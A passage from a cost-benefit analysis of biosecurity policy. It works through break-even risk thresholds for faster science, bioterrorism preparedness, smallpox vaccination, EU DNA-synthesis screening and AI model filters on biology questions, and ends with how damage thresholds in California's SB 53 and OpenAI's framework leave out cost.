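To combine the effects, Clancy values a healthy year of life as much as a 1% rise in income for 200 people for a year. He illustrates the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of danger could kill the child, in which case the grandchild is never born, so the cost is d multiplied by two lifetimes. Because the benefits arrive late, only the grandchild enjoys them. Higher income adds 0.125% to the grandchild's lifetime welfare and better health adds 0.261%. The costs and benefits are equal when:

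**2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d = 0.19%**

The full model gives a similar result. Faster science stops being beneficial overall when it raises annual mortality by 0.15%, or by 0.13% in a version with more realistic assumptions about health and population.

This break-even risk is each person's chance of death, so it is not directly comparable to the probability of a pandemic. COVID-19's 22.1 million excess deaths were 0.27% of the world's population, so an added mortality of 0.13% a year equals an additional pandemic of that size roughly every two years.

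### Superforecasters, experts and extinction

Clancy took his values of d from the 2022 forecasting tournament. He compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, so a return of 68 means that the dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good.

| | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added mortality per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Equivalent to one more COVID-sized pandemic every | 131 years | 7 years |
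| Return on science, simple health model | 326 | 239 |
| Return on science, realistic health model | 68 | 48 |
| Added extinction risk per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |

With no added danger, the realistic model gives a return of 69, so the risk that superforecasters predict hardly matters. The risk that experts predict removes about 30% of the value of science but is still less than a third of the level at which science would only break even. If deaths in survivable pandemics were the only concern, both groups' forecasts would support faster science.

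Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy everything that might come later. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the world's current welfare. In the realistic model, science does more harm than good in expectation if the future is worth more than about 19,000 such years using the superforecasters' estimates, or 95 years using the experts'. The experts' threshold is so low because a year of science yields a modest gain, which Clancy's figures put at about 0.03 years of current welfare, or 11 days, when the added danger is small. Someone who accepts the experts' forecast and expects civilisation to last a few more centuries should favour slowing science.

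Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to estimate lower risks. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. He also checked older expert forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and one apparently occurred.

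Even if the experts are right, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries already exist, in which case a pause would come too late. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by producing defences. Multiplying 25% by 50% twice gives about a 6% chance that extinction risk makes faster science a mistake.

A 6% chance of being wrong can dominate the calculation if the stakes are large enough. Clancy acknowledges this but does not calculate the effect, because he distrusts models so far outside historical experience. On his numbers, the 6% chance would outweigh the ordinary benefits if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of current welfare. This comparison omits the equally likely case in which faster science lowers the risk, which could cancel the effect. His conclusion that the world should pursue faster science and lower risk as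 separate goals is sensible, but it rests more on judgement than on the model.

### Objections to the model

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez asked Clancy why funders couldn't support good technologies and avoid dangerous ones. He replied that they sometimes can, but that many useful policies, such as letting more skilled scientists immigrate, speed up everything at once. It is also hard to predict where research will lead. For example, demand for video games paid for the chips that later made large language models possible.

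Clancy's reply defends the model for its original purpose but weakens it as a guide to AI safeguards. A filter on virology questions is a targeted policy, and the average return on science spending, which includes crop breeding and cancer trials, is weak evidence of the return on the small area of research that safeguards obstruct. Clancy exempts fields with unusually obvious risks, such as gain-of-function research, from his advice to set aside catastrophic risk when promoting science.

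Clancy ran a programme at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, that paid for efforts to make science more productive, so a negative answer would have undermined his own work. He did publish the assumptions that lead to a negative answer. His data have a more serious weakness, because few biorisk experts contributed forecasts, and he had to infer d and the start of the dangerous period from answers to other questions.

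The possibility that a pause comes too late deserves more attention. If the dangerous knowledge is already in published papers and people lack only the skill to use it, slowing biological research loses all the benefits of that research without reducing the danger. AI could supply the missing skill, so limits on AI systems might still reduce the risk when limits on biological research no longer could. The two kinds of slowdown therefore need separate estimates of r.

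### From all of science to a small part of biology

In the interview, Clancy put the world's annual spending on science at about $360 billion and the social value of each dollar spent at about $70, which makes a year of science worth about $25 trillion. These are dollars as valued by someone earning $50,000, so they are only roughly comparable with the earlier values of L.

One percentage point of annual pandemic risk costs 1% of L, the loss from a pandemic, each year. If L is $10 trillion, that is $100 billion a year, or 0.4% of the value of a year's science. A restriction that eliminated that percentage point of risk would therefore break even if it reduced each year's scientific progress worldwide by 0.4%. Slowing a field that makes up 2% of science by 20% would cause that reduction. The table repeats the calculation for smaller reductions in risk and for two other values of L. The first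 is $6 trillion, for an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people (Righetti's average) at $2.4 million per death. The second is $66 trillion, the worldwide cost of a COVID-sized epidemic.

| Annual risk removed | L = $6 trillion | L = $10 trillion | L = $66 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.24% of science | 0.40% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 points | 0.024% | 0.040% | 0.26% |
| 0.01 points | 0.0024% | 0.0040% | 0.026% |

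No single safeguard is likely to remove a full point. In a scenario with large AI uplift, even the combined safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey would remove only 0.85 points. The lower rows are more realistic for one developer's filter, and in those rows a small loss of research could outweigh the filter's benefit.

Suppose the blocked subjects make up 1% of science, AI would speed them up by 10%, and a filter removes half of that gain. The world then loses 0.05% of its scientific progress each year. That loss is worth $180 million at the cost of the research, or $12.6 billion at Clancy's estimate of its social value. To justify the larger loss at an L of $10 trillion, the filter would have to reduce risk by 0.13 percentage points. Both figures far exceed the $27 million estimated earlier for the time that 10,000 biologists lose to refusals. All three inputs are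 guesses, and the multiplier of 70 used to calculate social value matters as much as any of them.

That multiplier depends heavily on how much a government discounts the distant future. If it discounted welfare by a further 3% a year, benefits that take 74 years to arrive would lose almost nine tenths of their value, and the $12.6 billion would shrink to at most $1.4 billion. Losses from a pandemic in the next few years would hardly change. Comparing Clancy's $70 per dollar with pandemic losses discounted at 3%, as Bruns and Teran's are, therefore overstates the cost of restrictions relative to their benefits.

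Delaying research costs less than losing it. If a restriction sets a field back one year and the field then advances at its old pace, the cost is incurred only once. For a field that makes up 2% of science, that cost is about $500 billion, equal to five years of protection worth $100 billion a year. If the restriction slows the field every year, the cost keeps growing.

### How much AI speeds up biomedical research

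The 10% speed-up in the example isn't based on good measurements. A model may write code or suggest a protein in minutes, but patients in a clinical trial still need months or years to respond. If AI halved the 20 years that Clancy allows between a discovery and the resulting technology, people worldwide would on average wait 64 years for the benefits instead of 74, or 14% less. Faster discovery alone does little to shorten the remaining 54 years, which is how long the technology takes to spread.

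People usually cite Active Site's trial as evidence that AI gives attackers little help, but it is equally evidence that mid-2025 models gave honest beginners little help with the same tasks. Anyone who uses it to argue for a small r should also accept a smaller C. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine should also expect it to make some attackers more capable, unless medicine and attacks need different skills.

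The same tools can also make a pandemic less damaging, and so lower L, by speeding up vaccine development and outbreak detection. Researchers have responded quickly to such threats before. Clancy cites research showing that about 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were about COVID-19, and that there were more clinical trials for the disease than its expected death toll alone would predict.

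A safeguard that obstructs this work can therefore undo its own benefit. Suppose that a restriction cuts the probability of a pandemic by 10% but slows vaccine research enough to make the average pandemic 11% worse. The expected loss is almost unchanged, since 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, so whatever is spent on the restriction is wasted. *Pathogen Security* recounts Casadevall and Relman's warning that the post-2001 pathogen controls, which were meant to stop misuse, might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable. Letting vaccine and detection teams use unrestricted models saves them time and also reduces L, the loss if a pandemic occurs.

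## Break-even studies and how far the threshold moves

Forecasts of the probability of an attack can differ by a factor of hundreds, so some analysts instead calculate how high the probability would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Readers can then judge whether the real probability is higher. A measure is worth its cost when p × r × L exceeds C, so an analyst who fixes any three of these quantities can solve for the break-even value of the fourth.

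### A spending limit for preparedness

*The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997), an early study of this kind, solved for C. The three researchers, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), modelled attacks that exposed 100,000 people in a large city's suburb to one of three diseases. In the model, an anthrax attack without preventive treatment would kill 32,875 people and cost up to $26.2 billion. An attack with brucellosis, which rarely kills, would cost as little as $477.7 million.

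They treated preparedness as insurance. They reasoned that a government should spend no more each year than the reduction in the annual probability of an attack multiplied by the loss that treatment could avoid. They assumed a 1% annual chance of attack only for illustration. The table shows their annual spending limits for anthrax if prevention cuts that chance to 0.1%.

| Treatment begins | Annual limit, best assumptions | Annual limit, worst assumptions |
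|---|---|---|
| On the day of the attack | $201 million | $129 million |
| Three days later | $76 million | $47 million |
| Six days later | $9 million | $3 million |

Further prevention raises the limit only slightly when treatment starts on the first day. Cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% adds $20 million, and another tenfold cut adds $2 million, bringing the limit to $223.5 million.

Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that most of the money should go to rapid response. Their formula overstates the case for this because it counts only the losses that treatment would have avoided as the benefit of prevention, although preventing an attack averts the whole loss. Under the worst-case assumptions, an anthrax attack costs $18.1 billion, so lowering its probability by 0.9 percentage points is worth $163 million a year even if treatment would come six days late. That is about fifty times their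 limit of $3 million.

They also valued each death at no more than $790,440, the present value of an average American's future earnings. At the $14.2 million that US transport officials now use, the highest spending limit would be about $4 billion a year instead of $223.5 million. American civilian biodefence spending after 2001 was of a similar size, so whether it looks extravagant could depend on how deaths are valued. It depends just as much on the 1% probability, which nobody had estimated.

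The savings depend on drug stockpiles, laboratories and trained staff that the United States did not have. Russell (1997) warned in *Biologic terrorism*, a commentary in the same journal issue, that reaching the assumed level of preparedness would take "a major national effort". The limit is the most that such an effort could justifiably cost, but nobody had estimated its actual cost.

The study also measures a form of overreaction after an attack, in which people who were never exposed seek treatment. It assumes 5 to 15 of them for every exposed person. If an anthrax attack reached only a tenth as many people and treatment began on the fourth day or later, the treatment programme would lose between $13 million and $283 million.

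The same figures can give a threshold probability. A programme that cost $100 million a year and prevented nine in ten anthrax attacks of this size would be worth its cost if the annual chance of such an attack was above 0.42%. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the threshold falls to 0.024%.

### Smallpox vaccination

Smallpox no longer exists in nature, but after the anthrax letters American officials feared that someone might have kept the virus. The vaccine occasionally kills, so vaccinating people in advance meant accepting that some would die to guard against an attack that might never come.

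In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003) compared the deaths vaccination would cause with the deaths it would prevent, so they did not have to put a price on lives. They expected side effects to kill 25 people if the country vaccinated its health workers and 482 if it vaccinated the public as well. Vaccinating health workers would prevent more deaths than it caused if the probability of an attack on a single building was above 22%, or if the probability of a large attack on an airport was above 0.2%. Dividing the 25 deaths by each threshold implies that vaccination would save about 114 lives in the building attack and 12,500 in the airport attack.

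The vaccine's harm occurs once but its protection lasts for years, so these probabilities should cover the whole period of protection. A 0.2% probability over ten years is about 0.02% a year. Bozzette and colleagues favoured vaccinating health workers unless any attack was very unlikely, but favoured vaccinating the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely.

An individual faces a different calculation. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a CDC model, considers a 10% chance of an attack that causes 1,000 initial cases. In a country of 280 million, the average person would have a 1 in 2.8 million chance of being one of those cases, which is lower than the model's estimate of the risk of a serious reaction to the vaccine. Health workers would face more danger in an outbreak, but much of the benefit of vaccinating them would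 go to the patients they could then treat.

President Bush announced a smallpox vaccination campaign in December 2002. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the first phase was meant to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, and the second would have extended the offer to as many as 10 million health workers, police officers and firefighters. Vaccination began on 24 January 2003. The General Accounting Office's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) reports that 31,297 people had volunteered by 4 April, about 6% of the first target.

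The campaign had already begun to fail by then. In late March, three vaccinated people, two of them civilians, died of heart attacks. Investigators later found no more heart attacks than expected without the vaccine, but doctors had also seen heart inflammation, which the vaccine probably did cause in soldiers. Weekly vaccinations fell from 3,000–5,000 to a few hundred by the end of April. In August 2004, five people volunteered for vaccination. The civilian total never reached 40,000. The armed forces, which required vaccination for selected personnel, had vaccinated more than 450,000 people by August 2003 (PBS, 2003).

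There seems to be no published total cost for the civilian campaign. Much of the money must have gone to planning, which would have cost nearly the same however many people volunteered. If each of the 62 state, local and territorial governments involved assigned ten people to the campaign for six months, at $100,000 per person per year, the staff would have cost $31 million, or about $800 for each of the 38,000 people vaccinated. With 500,000 volunteers, it would have been $62 each.

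Low turnout also reduced the protection the money bought, but it is unclear by how much. If protection was proportional to the number of people vaccinated, it reached less than 8% of the planned level, and the threshold for the planning costs rose thirteenfold. But the CDC told GAO that as few as 50,000 vaccinated workers might be enough to respond to an attack. If so, the campaign vaccinated about three quarters of the workers it needed, and the original target was ten times too high.

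No smallpox attack came, so judged by its outcome, the campaign was an overreaction. Whether it was a bad decision depends on how likely officials thought an attack was. They never published a probability, so nobody outside the government could compare their judgement with the published thresholds. Bush said only that the government had no information that an attack was imminent. The National Academies, the parent body of the Institute of Medicine, later criticised the lack of an explicit scientific and public health rationale for the campaign.

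Some of the spending had benefits beyond smallpox. The National Academies' *Review of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention’s Smallpox Vaccination Program* credits the campaign with training health workers and greatly improving communication between public health agencies, doctors and the police. These gains would help in any outbreak, so attributing the whole cost to smallpox makes the threshold too high.

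### How far RAND Europe's estimates could fall

RAND Europe calculated break-even values for several inputs to its study of DNA synthesis screening. Each is the value at which the mandatory law's costs would equal its benefits in 2036, with every other input unchanged.

| Input | Assumed value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of a large pandemic in 2027 | 1% | 0.06% |
| Harm to the EU from one large pandemic | €12–28 trillion | €1 trillion |
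| Compliance with the law | Near-universal | 20% |
| Research that stops or leaves the EU | 0.6% | 11% |

The 0.06% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, so these margins may be narrower than they look. The law's benefits in 2036 are 5.6 times its costs. If all the benefits came from preventing large pandemics, they would fall in proportion to the probability, and the law would break even at 1% divided by 5.6, or 0.18%.

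The lower figure might reflect some smaller outbreaks and other incidents that the law would prevent even if large pandemics were very unlikely. But for the law to break even at 0.06%, preventing those other events would have to be worth about €690 million a year, or 70% of the law's €980 million cost.

The study's annex rules this out. It reports that the benefits change by 0.96% for each 1% change in the probability of a large pandemic, so about 96% of them come from large pandemics. The remaining 4% is worth €220 million, less than a quarter of the cost. Including it lowers the break-even only from 0.18% to 0.14%.

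The same problem affects two of the other values. The break-even harm calculated from the annex's figures is about €2.9 trillion, not €1 trillion. Lost research costs €470 million in 2036, and if that cost grows in proportion to the research lost, the law's costs exceed its benefits once about 6–7% of research is lost, rather than 11%. The study doesn't explain these differences, so the less favourable values are safer to use.

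The law has a good margin on those values if only one input is wrong. The 1% probability could be seven times too high before the costs exceeded the benefits. But several inputs could be wrong together. For the law to be worthwhile, the probability multiplied by the harm has to exceed about €29 billion a year. To break even at 0.3%, the forecasters' median, the average pandemic would have to cost the EU €9.6 trillion, about half of RAND Europe's central figure.

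The next table varies the size of the epidemic and keeps the probability at 1%. It assumes that harm is proportional to deaths, with COVID-19's 22.1 million deaths costing the EU €20 trillion.

| Deaths worldwide | Harm to the EU | Above €1 trillion? | Above €2.9 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | €0.09 trillion | No | No |
| 2.5 million | €2.3 trillion | Yes | No |
| 15 million | €13.6 trillion | Yes | Yes |

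Righetti's figure for lone attackers, an average of 2.5 million deaths, falls between the study's two inconsistent break-even values, so whether the law is justified depends on which value is used. At a probability of 0.3%, only the epidemic with 15 million deaths would justify the law under either version of the study's figures.

Assuming that harm is proportional to deaths probably understates the law's benefit. If a tenth of COVID-19's harm, or €2 trillion, came from disruption that any alarming epidemic would cause, the epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would cost the EU €4 trillion, which exceeds both break-even thresholds. The epidemic with 100,000 deaths would cost €2.1 trillion, which exceeds the lower one.

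### Thresholds for three measures

The estimates collected so far are enough to calculate thresholds for an EU screening law, one developer's filter on biological questions, and a broad restriction on AI in biology. The table gives a low, middle and high value for each input.

| Input | EU screening law | Answer filter | Broad restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | €0.09, €2.3 or €20 trillion | $0.24, $6 or $66 trillion | $0.24, $6 or $66 trillion |
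| r | 0.4%, 1.5% or 2.2% | 1%, 10% or 67% | 1%, 10% or 67% |
| C, per year | €130, €420 or €960 million | $77 million, $460 million or $2.75 billion | $0.25, $12.6 or $25 billion |

The values of L represent epidemics that kill 100,000, 2.5 million and 22.1 million people. They include only harm to the EU for the screening law, but worldwide harm for the AI measures.

For screening, C is RAND Europe's estimate for 2027, with its 90% interval. The middle r is the share of all large-pandemic risk that the law removes in the model. The low r is the share if screening works a quarter as well, and the high r is the share if sellers also apply the EU's rules to customers outside the EU.

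The filter's cost is $50 million for computing plus the value of the time that biologists lose to wrongful refusals, assuming 10,000, 150,000 or a million biologists are affected. The broad restriction costs $250 million a year if it removes half of the biological uses of open models, $12.6 billion if it reduces the world's scientific progress by 0.05%, and $25 billion if open models disappear and users have no substitute.

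For the AI measures, r is a share of the risk that AI adds. The 1% and 10% come from the earlier worked examples. The 67% is derived from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, which implies that screening and model safeguards together would remove up to 89% of the added risk. If the two worked independently and equally well, each alone would remove 67%.

| Inputs | EU screening law | Answer filter | Broad restriction |
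|---|---|---|---|
| All at their middle values | 1.2% | 0.077% | 2.1% |
| L low | 31% | 1.9% | 53% |
| L high | 0.14% | 0.007% | 0.19% |
| r low | 4.6% | 0.77% | 21% |
| r high | 0.83% | 0.011% | 0.31% |
| C low | 0.38% | 0.013% | 0.042% |
| C high | 2.8% | 0.46% | 4.2% |
| All favourable | 0.03% | 0.0002% | 0.0006% |
| All unfavourable | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

The screening thresholds apply to the annual probability of any human-caused pandemic, while the thresholds for the filter and the broad restriction apply only to the probability that AI adds. Assuming a 10% chance that AI has passed both of Righetti's tests, AI adds 0.09 percentage points to the annual probability. That is just above the filter's middle threshold of 0.077 points and far below the broad restriction's threshold of 2.1 points.

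A broad restriction might stop more attacks than a filter, but in the middle case it costs 27 times as much, so it would have to remove 27 times as much risk to have the same threshold. That is impossible if the filter removes 10% of the added risk. If the filter removes only 1%, because attackers can switch to another developer's model, a restriction that covered every developer and removed 27% would have the same threshold.

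### Which inputs matter most

Dividing the highest threshold by the lowest, with the other inputs at their middle values, shows how much each input matters.

| Input | EU screening law | Answer filter | Broad restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 220 | 275 | 275 |
| C | 7 | 36 | 100 |
| r | 6 | 67 | 67 |

The size of the epidemic affects the threshold most for every measure. The next most important factor is how well the measure works for the filter, and cost for the broad restriction. More laboratory trials of AI uplift would improve the estimate of p, which analysts compare with the threshold, but they would not narrow the range of either threshold.

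This ranking depends on how wide each input's range is, and the range for L runs from the smallest epidemic that the survey counted to the largest pandemic in a century. If L covers only epidemics that kill between 2.5 million and 22.1 million people, it moves the threshold by a factor of 9 for screening and 11 for the AI measures. L then matters less than r for the filter and less than C for the broad restriction. But narrowing L doesn't make the decision easier, because the analyst must then estimate the probability of an epidemic that large, which moves most of the uncertainty from L to p.

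### Shared benefits, overlapping measures and the worst case

A country that acts alone can have a much higher threshold than the world as a whole. A country that would suffer 5% of the world's losses but paid for the whole filter would have a threshold of 1.5%, compared with 0.077% for the world.

Suppose twenty equal countries can each spend $1 billion a year on a measure that averts $10 billion of expected losses worldwide. Each gains only $500 million from its own measure, so none has a financial reason to act alone. If all twenty act and the benefits add up, each pays $1 billion and gains $10 billion.

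Counting foreign users can push the calculation the other way, because biologists in other countries also lose time when an American developer filters its model's answers. A US government that counted only effects on Americans would leave out part of C as well as part of L, so its threshold could be too high or too low.

Measures also overlap. If one measure removes a share r₁ of the risk and a second independently removes a share r₂ of what remains, the second removes only r₂(1 − r₁) of the original risk, so its threshold rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r₁). If screening had already removed 67% of the AI-added risk, the filter's middle threshold would rise from 0.077% to 0.23%.

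In the anthrax model of Kaufmann and colleagues, preventing an attack is worth much less if treatment can start quickly. On their best assumptions, cutting the annual chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1% is worth $236 million a year by itself. If treatment can start on the day of the attack, an attack costs $3.8 billion instead of $26.2 billion, and the same prevention is worth only $34 million a year. An agency that added the full value of rapid treatment to the $236 million would count many of the same losses twice.

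Some measures reinforce each other instead. Each extra seller that screens makes the other sellers' screening more useful, so the threshold for persuading the last few to comply may be lower than for the first few.

The average loss also depends on the largest epidemic that the analyst allows. Suppose that the smallest epidemic that counts kills 100,000 people, and that the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls by a factor of about three, or more exactly √10, for each tenfold increase in deaths. The average is then:

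**average deaths = √(smallest death toll × largest death toll)**

The table applies this to the filter, with r and C at their middle values and each death valued at $2.4 million.

| Largest epidemic allowed | Average deaths | Filter's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 1 million | 0.19% |
| 100 million | 3.2 million | 0.061% |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 0.019% |
| 8 billion | 28 million | 0.007% |

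Raising the cap from 10 million deaths to the whole of humanity lowers the threshold by a factor of 28, and no past event shows where the cap should be. The rate at which larger epidemics become rarer is also an assumption. If epidemics ten times larger were ten times rarer, raising the cap would matter much less. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent lowers the threshold further, and it also lowers Clancy's break-even risk for science.

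### Damage lines that leave out cost

Some laws and company policies set a threshold for the amount of harm instead of its probability. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

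Neither definition includes the cost of preventing the damage. Three events that all exceed California's damage cutoff have very different break-even thresholds for the filter. At the middle values of r and C, the filter would cost $460 million a year and avert an average of $100 million per $1 billion incident, so it could never pay for itself if that were the only danger. Its threshold is 2.3% a year for a $200 billion incident and 0.007% for a COVID-sized pandemic.

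The thresholds for deaths and for money don't always match either. At $14.2 million per death, California's threshold of 50 deaths comes to $710 million, close to its financial threshold of $1 billion. But 5,000 deaths come to $71 billion, and reaching $200 billion would take about 14,000, so OpenAI's definition treats some deaths as more serious than an equal financial loss.

A damage threshold is still useful for deciding which dangers a company must study. SB 53 mainly uses its definition this way, and assessing a danger costs far less than restricting a model. A fixed threshold is also easy to state in law. If the law also weighed the cost of safeguards, companies could avoid their duties by exaggerating that cost, and regulators would struggle to check their estimates.

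The omission matters more when a company uses the line to decide which safeguards to build. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and whoever decides what is sufficient presumably considers some cost. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. This reasonably allows for a smaller r, but OpenAI can make the adjustment without publishing an estimate of r or C.
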